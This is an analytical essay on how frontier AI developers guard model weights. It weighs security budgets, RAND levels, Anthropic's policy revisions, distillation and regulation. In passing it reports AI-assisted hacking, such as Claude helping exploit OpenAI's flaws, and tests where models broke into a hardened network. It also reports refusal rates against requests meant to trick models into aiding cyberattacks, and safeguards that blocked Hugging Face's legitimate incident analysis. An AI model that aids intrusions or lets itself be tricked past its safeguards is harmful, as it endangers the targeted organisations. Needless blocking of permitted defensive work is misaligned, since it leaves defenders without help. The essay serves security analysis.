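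### A way into OpenAI's code

In *Hacking OpenAI*, rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob (2026), the online handles of three researchers at the security company Hacktron, describe how they combined two serious flaws to take over several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts on 25 July 2026. Through those accounts they reached the company's private code. They proved they had access by submitting a proposed change to the code, so they didn't have to read anything secret. They used Anthropic's Claude to help exploit the flaws and reported the flaws to OpenAI, which paid them $6,500, according to Waqas (2026), in *Cybersecurity Startup Uses Claude AI to Hack OpenAI, Earns $6,500 Bug Bounty*.

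Hacktron didn't claim to have reached any weights, and a developer can keep its weights well separated from its private code. Private code is closer to the training methods that RAND's experts thought were hard to protect. The case still counts against the assumption that only a state could get that far inside a leading developer.

OpenAI's $6,500 payment was a bargain, because with $2 billion at stake it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a theft by one in 300,000. But a bounty attracts people who want to stay within the law, and a state could easily offer more for the same access. The payment is also a poor guide to what the attack cost to develop, which a defender would most like to know.

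### What cheap attempts do to the odds

RAND's lowest security level, SL1, is meant to stop attackers who can spend up to $1,000 on an operation. That now pays for five runs, at the median cost, of the kind that beat Zero Energy. The $1 million available to an attacker at SL3 pays for almost 6,000 such runs.

At such prices, the computing cost of an attempt deters hardly anyone. If a model is worth $1 billion to a thief and an attempt costs $168, trying is worthwhile unless the chance of success is below about one in six million. No defence is that reliable, so if computing were the only expense, Brundage's goal of making theft more expensive than training would be out of reach. But a thief may also need months of preparation, as the Binance thieves did, and has to move a huge file while risking exposure. To deter thieves, a developer has to make the rest of the theft harder and riskier.

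A developer can offset more attempts by adding defences, if the defences are independent. Three defences that each fail 20 per cent of the time keep the chance of a theft to 8 per cent over ten attempts. If the number of attempts rises to 1,000, adding three more defences brings the chance down to 6 per cent. Better attackers are harder to offset than more numerous ones. If each defence fails 40 per cent of the time, six defences leave a 98 per cent chance of theft over 1,000 attempts, and the developer needs 11 to get below 6 per cent.

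The Zero Energy results suggest that a model's skill is a bigger worry than the number of attempts. The older model never got in and the newer ones always did, so running the older one another thousand times might have achieved nothing. Repeated attempts by one model may succeed or fail together, like Lohn's worms. In Gordon and Loeb's breach probability function, a new model can suddenly raise the initial vulnerability, v, without any change in the developer's systems, so a security budget that was right may be much too small a few months later.

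Safeguards keep some of this ability away from criminals. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each request had an independent chance of working, an attacker would need about 12 tries on average with Astra, instead of two or three with GPT-5.6 Sol. That would slow attackers without stopping them, although OpenAI also watches for suspicious accounts.

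Models that anyone can download offer much less resistance. In mid-2026 AISI tested two Chinese ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and safeguards barely hindered the tests. The models were also cheap to use. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's comparable models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

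### Whether defenders gain as much

Defenders can use the same tools, and some had a head start. Anthropic gave software makers early access to Mythos Preview so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had anything similar. *When AI Leaves the Lab* (DSIT and National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), 2026) reports that British officials held weekly sessions using frontier models to scan the government's published code. By autumn, the Linux kernel project had fixed more than 1,000 flaws in a single month, NCSC head Richard Horne said in a speech covered in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

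Horne's colleague Dave Chismon thinks attackers still gain more from AI than defenders do. An attacker's AI can detect at once whether an attack has worked, but defence often has no clear sign of success. A failed attack also does the attacker little harm, while a botched repair can shut down the system the defender is trying to protect. A person therefore has to weigh each defensive step and take responsibility for it, which gives up much of AI's speed.

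At the start of November, experts had not yet seen attacks increase in line with the number of flaws found. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). It attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to freely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. None of the weaknesses that the attackers exploited was new, so releasing patches faster does little to help an organisation that doesn't install them.

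Safeguards can also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face's staff tried to use Claude models to analyse a break-in at the company, the safeguards blocked the requests because the records contained live attack commands. The staff had to use GLM-5.2 on their own machines to piece together about 17,600 logged events.

A frontier developer is better placed than most defenders because it can use its strongest model before anyone outside has it, and without the safeguards. At $168 a run, testing a network once a week would cost less than $9,000 a year in computing. Fixing the problems those tests find, without interrupting a service that millions of people use, would cost far more.

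Offline storage and hardware limits on outgoing data also protect weights without requiring flawless software, and they work however clever the intruder is. Cheap AI attacks are therefore a reason to shift spending towards these physical protections and away from software that has to be flawless.

### Copying a model through its answers

A rival that wants a model's abilities may not need to steal its weights. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of "industrial-scale" distillation. According to MeriTalk, the companies had taken billions of tokens from millions of exchanges with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of how the companies develop models (quoted in SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale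 Distillation of Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and thought the Chinese government probably knew. China rejected the accusations (Associated Press, 2026).

In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese laboratories of illicitly extracting Claude's abilities, according to Michigan Public (2026). Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If the average answer ran to 1,000 tokens and a million tokens cost $25, the exchanges would have cost about $400,000. That is far less than the hundreds of millions of dollars it costs to train a frontier model, though the laboratories still had to train their own models on the answers.

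American developers have a commercial interest in making Chinese rivals look like copyists, and counting exchanges doesn't measure how much a rival learned from them. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote cautiously in an April memo that the resulting models "appear to" match American ones at a fraction of the cost.

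Brundage argued in early 2025 that people overstate what distillation can do. He was responding to the reasonable question of why a developer should pay to guard its weights if rivals can get most of a model for so little. He hadn't seen anyone prove that DeepSeek's R1 learned from OpenAI's o1, and even if it did, R1 still scored below OpenAI's best models on various tests. He expected that in some cases an attacker would still want the weights themselves.

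AISI's comparison of open models is a more recent check on that reply. It includes GLM-5.2 from Z.AI and V4-Pro from DeepSeek, two of the companies the US agencies named, so the results reflect whatever those companies gained from distillation as well as from their own research. On short security tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier. On long simulated attacks, it only matched a model nearly seven months older, and V4-Pro did worse. AISI gives the long tests less weight because it has only a few.

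So Brundage was right that copies fall short, and they seem to lag most on long, difficult work, where a frontier model is most valuable. But they are only months behind, and the gap has been shrinking. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months for most of 2025. It also warned that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that closed ones have made since April 2026.

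Distillation is also limited to models that outsiders can query, and this limit matters more for security spending. If a developer keeps its strongest model for internal research, a rival can't learn from the model's answers, and stealing the weights becomes the most direct way to get it. Blocking distillation of public models would also make their weights worth more to a thief, because copies would fall further behind.

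### When running the model is the main expense

Ord argues that longer reasoning makes weights less worth stealing, and he offers a rough formula that helps quantify this. It treats the cost of training as the number of weights multiplied by the number of training tokens, and the cost of running the model as the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens it generates. The number of weights cancels out when the two costs are compared, so their ratio depends only on the token counts.

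Suppose a model was trained on ten trillion tokens, Ord's round figure, and a thief wants to use it to answer a billion questions. At 1,000 tokens an answer, running the model takes a tenth as much computing as training it did, so stealing the weights saves the thief about 91 per cent of the computing needed to train and run it. At 100,000 tokens an answer, running the model takes ten times as much computing as training, and the theft saves only 9 per cent.

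This argument is good for a thief who wants to use the model commercially, but much weaker for a spy. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run against Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, so a thousand such attacks would take about 73 billion, less than 1 per cent of the training tokens in Ord's example. A state that stole a model for a limited number of important operations would therefore save nearly the whole cost.

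Ord's conclusion also assumes that spending on training stops growing. He considers another possibility, that developers use long reasoning to produce training data for the next model, which then gives equally good answers with less reasoning. The weights would then contain the benefit of that computing, making them more attractive to steal.

### What a substitute leaves to protect

An invented example combines these effects. Suppose a theft does $100 million of damage a month for 20 months, or $2 billion in total, before the model becomes obsolete. If a substitute, such as a free or distilled model, would let the same people do part of that damage anyway, preventing the theft averts only the rest. The last two columns are for the security measure from the earlier example, which costs $40 million a year and halves a 10 per cent yearly chance of theft.

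| Substitute arrives | Share of the damage it allows anyway | Damage due to the theft | Expected loss averted per year | ROSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | – | $2,000 million | $100 million | 150% |
| After 10 months | 80% | $1,200 million | $60 million | 50% |
| After 5 months | 50% | $1,250 million | $62.5 million | 56% |
| After 5 months | 80% | $800 million | $40 million | 0% |
| At once | 80% | $400 million | $20 million | −50% |

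In the fourth row, the theft does $500 million of damage before the substitute arrives and $20 million a month for the remaining 15 months. The total is 60 per cent less than without a substitute, and the measure only just breaks even. Some security is still worth buying. With the figures used earlier for the dividing formula, the substitute lowers the best budget from $90 million to $53 million, and a substitute available immediately lowers it only to $35 million.

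A stolen model may do the most harm in the months before a substitute arrives. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. If somebody steals a model that can break into a hardened network for $168 and removes its safeguards, defenders lose that time.

A thief can also choose when to steal. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, suggests that developers might tighten security so much after a first theft that attackers get only "one chance", though he wouldn't be surprised if they got many. A state that expected only one chance would do better to wait for a model with no foreseeable substitute, such as one the developer keeps to itself, than to steal one that free models will match in five months. The absence of thefts so far may therefore be very weak evidence about the risk to the models that most need protecting.

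## What developers disclose about their security and how they justify it

A company deciding how well to guard its weights trades security against money and speed, explicitly or not. Developers' documents record some of these choices, but they are biased evidence because a company benefits from looking safe and can't describe every weakness without helping attackers. An admission of weakness is therefore more informative than a claim of strong security, and Anthropic has published several such admissions.

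### How Anthropic's promise changed

Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. If a model became able to do certain dangerous things, such as help somebody make a biological weapon, the company would have to protect it against misuse and theft to a matching standard. Anthropic called these standards AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are separate from RAND's security levels. The policy defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels mostly undefined.

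The 2023 version summarized the aim of ASL-3 security as making theft unlikely for attackers without state backing and significantly expensive for states. The second aim resembles Brundage's but doesn't specify an amount. The ASL-3 plans Anthropic published in October 2024 were mostly ordinary good practice. To get temporary access to the weights, staff would have to give a reason, get a colleague's approval and use a hardware key. The company would also sweep its premises for listening devices and plant fake weights to catch intruders.

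In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard and then applied ASL-3 to a model for the first time. Previously, the only insiders the standard explicitly excluded from the threats it covered were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 of the policy excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Anthropic (2026) calls this a minor revision in its public record of changes to the policy. Anthropic may have made the change because nobody could meet the old standard, or because keeping to it would have put a release at risk.

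Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. Version 3.0 separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the industry should do. Explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had met ASL-3 "at reasonable costs" but that one company might be unable to meet higher standards alone, and quoted RAND's judgement that SL5 is "currently not possible". It also complained that governments had moved slowly, and that tests often left it unclear whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold. This uncertainty, it said, made it hard to persuade others to act.

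RAND's judgement supports only part of this argument, because the impossibility of SL5 doesn't explain why a company would avoid a firm promise to reach SL4. SL4 lies between Anthropic's current level and SL5, and *AI Security Priorities* estimates that companies could reach it in two to three years with private money.

Version 3.0 replaces fixed promises about the higher levels with a published list of goals that Anthropic grades itself on. The company said it could have kept the old structure by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that they were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. That is a fair point, but a promise made before training protects a company from its own reluctance to shelve a model it has already paid for, and a goal the company can revise gives much less protection.

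In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) writes that he takes such policies seriously but no longer literally. If a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, he expects the developer to move the threshold. He thinks developers should honour a threshold even when they believe crossing it shouldn't count, because people under pressure to release a model will find reasons to dismiss the crossing.

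### What Anthropic leaves undefended

In August 2026 Anthropic published a Risk Report covering February to July. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of it, the appendix on weights describes defences meant to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that combine previously unknown flaws. Anthropic added that no frontier developer, itself included, currently meets the higher standard of defending against these attackers.

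Anthropic can't inspect its rivals' systems, so its remark about them is an informed guess, but its remark about itself is an admission. That admission seems at odds with the company's own recommendations. According to thezvi, Anthropic thinks the whole industry should make sure that stolen weights don't significantly raise the risk of catastrophe, even when malicious insiders have high levels of access.

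According to the appendix, protecting weights will get harder for three reasons. Anthropic is adding computing capacity from several providers, some with less mature security than others. Models are improving faster than defences. And stealing the weights becomes more attractive as developers close off other ways to access a model's abilities, for instance by checking customers' identities and hindering distillation.

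If that last prediction is right, a developer that blocks distillation should spend more on protecting its weights. In the earlier example, delaying a substitute's arrival from five months to ten raised the return on a security measure from zero to 50 per cent.

The Risk Report also disclosed Model 2, which Anthropic keeps for internal use and describes as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Nobody outside Anthropic can distil it, so a thief who expected only one chance would wait for a model like this. thezvi thinks the theft of Model 2 would be extremely bad and objects that Anthropic still guards its weights only to ASL-3.

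The appendix lists ten protections, including limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must approve access to weights. Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of them without saying which six. Publishing the caveats might help a thief, but without them outsiders can't estimate the remaining risk of theft.

The report does include some arithmetic for biological weapons. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Anthropic reasons that a 1 per cent yearly chance of a disaster as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage, which implies that the disaster would cost $20 trillion or more. If stealing a model raised the yearly chance of such a disaster by only one in 10,000, the expected harm would be $2 billion a year, nearly all of it to people outside the company.

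Anthropic also concludes that its continued development of AI passes a cost-benefit test. It counts its safety research, its support for some AI laws and the example it sets to other companies as benefits. thezvi replies that the company "would think that" and can't be objective, though he sees both sides. The test does at least cover whether to build the models at all, which a security budget does not. But Anthropic chose which benefits to count and how to weigh them, and it gains the most from a positive answer.

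### Whether Anthropic keeps its own promise

Even the narrower ASL-3 standard led to a public argument online while version 2.2 of the policy was in force. A critic pointed out that Anthropic runs its models in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and that many people at those companies can reach the machines. He thought a mildly sophisticated team with unlimited physical access to a typical rack could extract the weights unencrypted. The three companies also have commercial reasons to want the weights. Since the standard covers corporate espionage, he concluded that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy.

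The argument was partly about the definition of a sophisticated insider. Under the policy, insiders were sophisticated, and so out of scope, if they had standing access to systems that process weights or could ask for temporary access. Read literally, that might exempt thousands of people at the cloud companies, and the promise would cover very little. Someone at Anthropic replied that he had understood the term to mean people with authorised access to the weights themselves, a much smaller group. He thought the company had promised to stop data-centre workers without that authorisation, and his impression was that it did so. But he couldn't explain why the policy was worded that way, and he wasn't personally confident about how hard such a theft would be.

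Another participant defended the cloud companies, pointing out that Amazon designed its servers so that no employee can read a customer's data, and that an outside security firm found no gaps in that design. The critic answered that such protections have a long history of failing against people who can take the hardware apart, and that Anthropic's own research on secure hardware implied that today's data centres weren't good enough.

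Neither side proved its case, and outsiders can't settle the dispute without inspecting the servers. The critic is right that physical access is a serious weakness. His argument is weaker on motive, because a cloud company caught stealing from a customer could lose many others, though that risk wouldn't deter a bribed technician or a foreign spy on its staff.

An incident in April 2026 supports the general concern about partners. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get an access key. They used it to run models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, which they could reach for about two weeks. They didn't get any weights. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but it learned from an outside tip.

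The two weeks matter more than the 90 minutes. A developer with a two-terabyte model has to keep outgoing traffic below about 1.1 gigabits a second to give staff four hours to catch a thief. If an intruder on the machines that hold the weights could go unnoticed for two weeks, the limit would have to be about 13 megabits a second, roughly 80 times stricter.

### The December security reviews

The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, according to two people familiar with the security reviews. Faisal (2026) describes the story in detail in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* and notes that Reuters could not independently verify it.

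Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council and has examined both developers' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". She considers SL3 well below the level needed to keep out a state like China. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thought the companies' spending on security did not match the risks they describe. According to Mehta, she added that they "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

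Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. This limitation could have biased the result in either direction, because an outside assessor can miss both defences and weaknesses that are visible only to insiders.

The result agrees with what Anthropic has published. SL3 should stop criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders. ASL-3 covers criminals and corporate spies but not sophisticated insiders, so a company that met ASL-3 exactly would fall slightly short of SL3. The reviews' rating of OpenAI is harder to check this way because it relies on the newspaper's two sources and on Rosen.

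### What other developers promise

Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale directly. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommends roughly SL2 for models that could greatly help someone carry out a biological or cyber attack, SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could fully automate it. Anthropic applies ASL-3 to models that might help with biological weapons. For a similar danger, DeepMind aims to stop a lone professional with $10,000, while Anthropic aims to stop a criminal syndicate with up to $1 million. Their standards would probably be closer if both companies had started from the same estimate of the damage.

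The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires strong security controls for models with high-risk capabilities. It describes practices, such as layered defences and strict access management, instead of choosing a RAND security level. xAI said in August 2025 that its security was good enough to stop a motivated non-state attacker from stealing its critical model information. xAI and Anthropic therefore both set the limit of their protection at about the same point, between private attackers and states.

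Several of these policies depend on what rivals do. OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided it said so publicly and judged that the change wouldn't meaningfully raise overall risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has an appendix headed "Commitments Related to Competitors". Google DeepMind argued that one company's security does much less good if the rest of the field doesn't match it.

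For example, suppose five developers have equally good models, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance a year of losing its weights. The chance that at least one model gets out in a year is 41 per cent. If one developer makes its weights impossible to steal, that chance falls only to 34 per cent, because a thief can still get an equivalent model from the other four. Perfect security at all five would eliminate the risk, a reduction more than six times as large. Each company can therefore truthfully say that improving its own security would do little to protect the public, even though the five together leave a large risk in place.

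### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the company protects the weights of unreleased models, but the law doesn't set a standard for that protection, so a developer that accurately described SL2 security would comply.

Developers also have to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury, so if a foreign government secretly copied a model and used it for espionage, the developer might never have to report it. This makes the risk harder to estimate, since the public record of thefts already depends on victims choosing to disclose them.

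A violation of SB 53 can cost a developer up to $1 million, an amount Anthropic took in about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. In the earlier example, the larger budget was worth choosing only if a penalty cost the developer more than $150 million on average, so the fine is far too small to change a decision of that size. The law works mainly by making companies state publicly what they do, which gives critics and customers claims to check.

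Companies can follow the European Union's code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed it. Signatories must name the attackers that their security should stop, taking account of what their models can do, and put suitable protections in place. They must report a theft of weights within five days of learning of it, even if no one is hurt. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, which for Anthropic would be about $2 billion at its recent rate of revenue.

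The code also includes some cost-benefit reasoning. It exempts a model from the security requirements if anyone can already download a more capable one, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

The code also sets a minimum that SB 53 lacks. A company's security goal has to cover attacks by insiders, by outsiders without a state's backing and by any other attackers it expects. The code doesn't name states, so a company has to plan for state attackers only if it expects them.

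### What Anthropic gave up in 2026

Anthropic's policies, list of goals and accounts of its security work contain no security budget. The closest thing to one is a description of the people and projects the company moved. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company decided in early April that its exposure was "growing faster than our defenses". Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and the company was adding autonomous agents and new machines faster than its old controls could handle.

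It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, took some researchers off model training, and paused most new product features. Each team had to meet strict conditions before returning to its normal work, and most had done so by early summer. Among other results, fewer people and programs had standing access to the systems that hold weights, and computing clusters blocked all unapproved outgoing traffic.

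If an engineer costs $1 million a year (an invented figure), 150 of them cost about $38 million for three months. Pausing the features may have cost much more. If they would have raised the next quarter's revenue by just 1 per cent, the pause cost $170 million in sales. Even a published security budget would then have left out most of the cost, which is consistent with Brundage's view that the main downside of security is lost speed.

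Anthropic's finances suggest it could afford to pay more for security. A securities filing in November 2026 put its revenue at $17 billion for the third quarter and its future spending commitments, mostly for computing, at about $895 billion. The socially best budget in the invented example, $306 million a year, would be less than half a per cent of revenue at that rate. A $30 billion SL5 facility would equal about 3 per cent of the commitments. If the security itself accounted for only $5 billion of that, the share would be about 0.6 per cent. But Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter, and three months of spending at $306 million a year would have increased that loss by about 13 per cent.

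The trade-offs also appear in the Frontier Safety Roadmap, the list of goals that came with version 3.0. In May, Anthropic postponed part of a project on extreme security from 15 May to 30 September so that the same people could work on general hardening, which it expected to do more good. Anthropic also doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thinks powerful AI may arrive.

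By October, Anthropic had built a prototype of an isolated environment and run real work in it to see how much it would reduce productivity. Anthropic hasn't published that figure, which is the one RAND's experts disagreed about most. The company had put off the matching physical security "in favor of other work", but it planned to start running models in isolated environments soon. It had also built a prototype that checks whether a server's answers came from the right weights. This kind of check is the idea behind the 200-day delay to a covert theft.

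Anthropic aims to finish a "strong majority" of its general security improvements by July 2027, but it thinks AI could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. The models most worth stealing could therefore arrive some months before those improvements are finished.

### Trade-off, competition or impossibility

A lack of known methods can explain why developers haven't reached SL5, but not why they would be rated at or just below SL3. RAND described SL3 in 2024 in terms of existing methods, and *AI Security Priorities* estimates that a company could reach it in about a year. With more money and staff time, developers could add most of the protections they lack below SL4.

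A company that weighs costs against benefits would make the cheapest reductions in risk first and spend more as its models become more valuable. The spring hardening effort fits this well, since Anthropic acted when it saw that Mythos had become a more attractive target, and it chose broad improvements over a slower and less certain project. It also tested productivity, as a company would if it wanted to compare costs with benefits. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that developers have been recruiting from American intelligence agencies, which suggests that they take state attackers seriously even if they can't yet keep them out.

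The security budget itself would be a better test of whether a developer weighs costs against benefits. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about 12 times that of a year earlier. If the damage from a theft rose in proportion, the best budget in the hypothetical Gordon–Loeb example would rise from $90 million to about $340 million. Such a developer should therefore have increased its security spending severalfold in that year. Anthropic could show whether it did by publishing its security spending for both periods.

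If competitive pressure explains developers' choices, we would expect a different pattern, in which companies readily pay for security that costs only money but put off whatever slows their research. The measures Rosen says are missing fit this pattern. Mehta reports that Rosen wants developers to isolate their systems, control their suppliers more strictly and restrict what employees can reach, and that she accepts this could slow model development. The clauses about rivals in the developers' policies also fit. But competition alone would not have led Anthropic to pause most new features while it was racing other developers.

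Competition justifies weak security only if theft is unlikely or a stolen model is soon out of date. Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, which had studied the developers' security, told The Washington Times (2024) that people often excused weak security by saying that China would otherwise catch up. He called that "an illusion". If a rival state can copy the weights, a developer that skips security to move faster also speeds up the rival.

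Below SL4, the record looks most like a private trade-off made under competitive pressure. The trade-off and the pressure are hard to separate, because how much a company loses by delaying depends on how fast its rivals move. A company could weigh everything that matters to it and conclude that SL3 is enough without counting the harm to outsiders.

A rule that slowed every leading developer equally would help show why companies resist isolated networks. If they accepted the networks willingly once their rivals had to use them too, fear of falling behind was the main obstacle. If they still resisted, they probably think the protection isn't worth it to them. Neuberger's proposal to require more of developers would test this, although a rule that bound only American companies would leave them worried about foreign ones.
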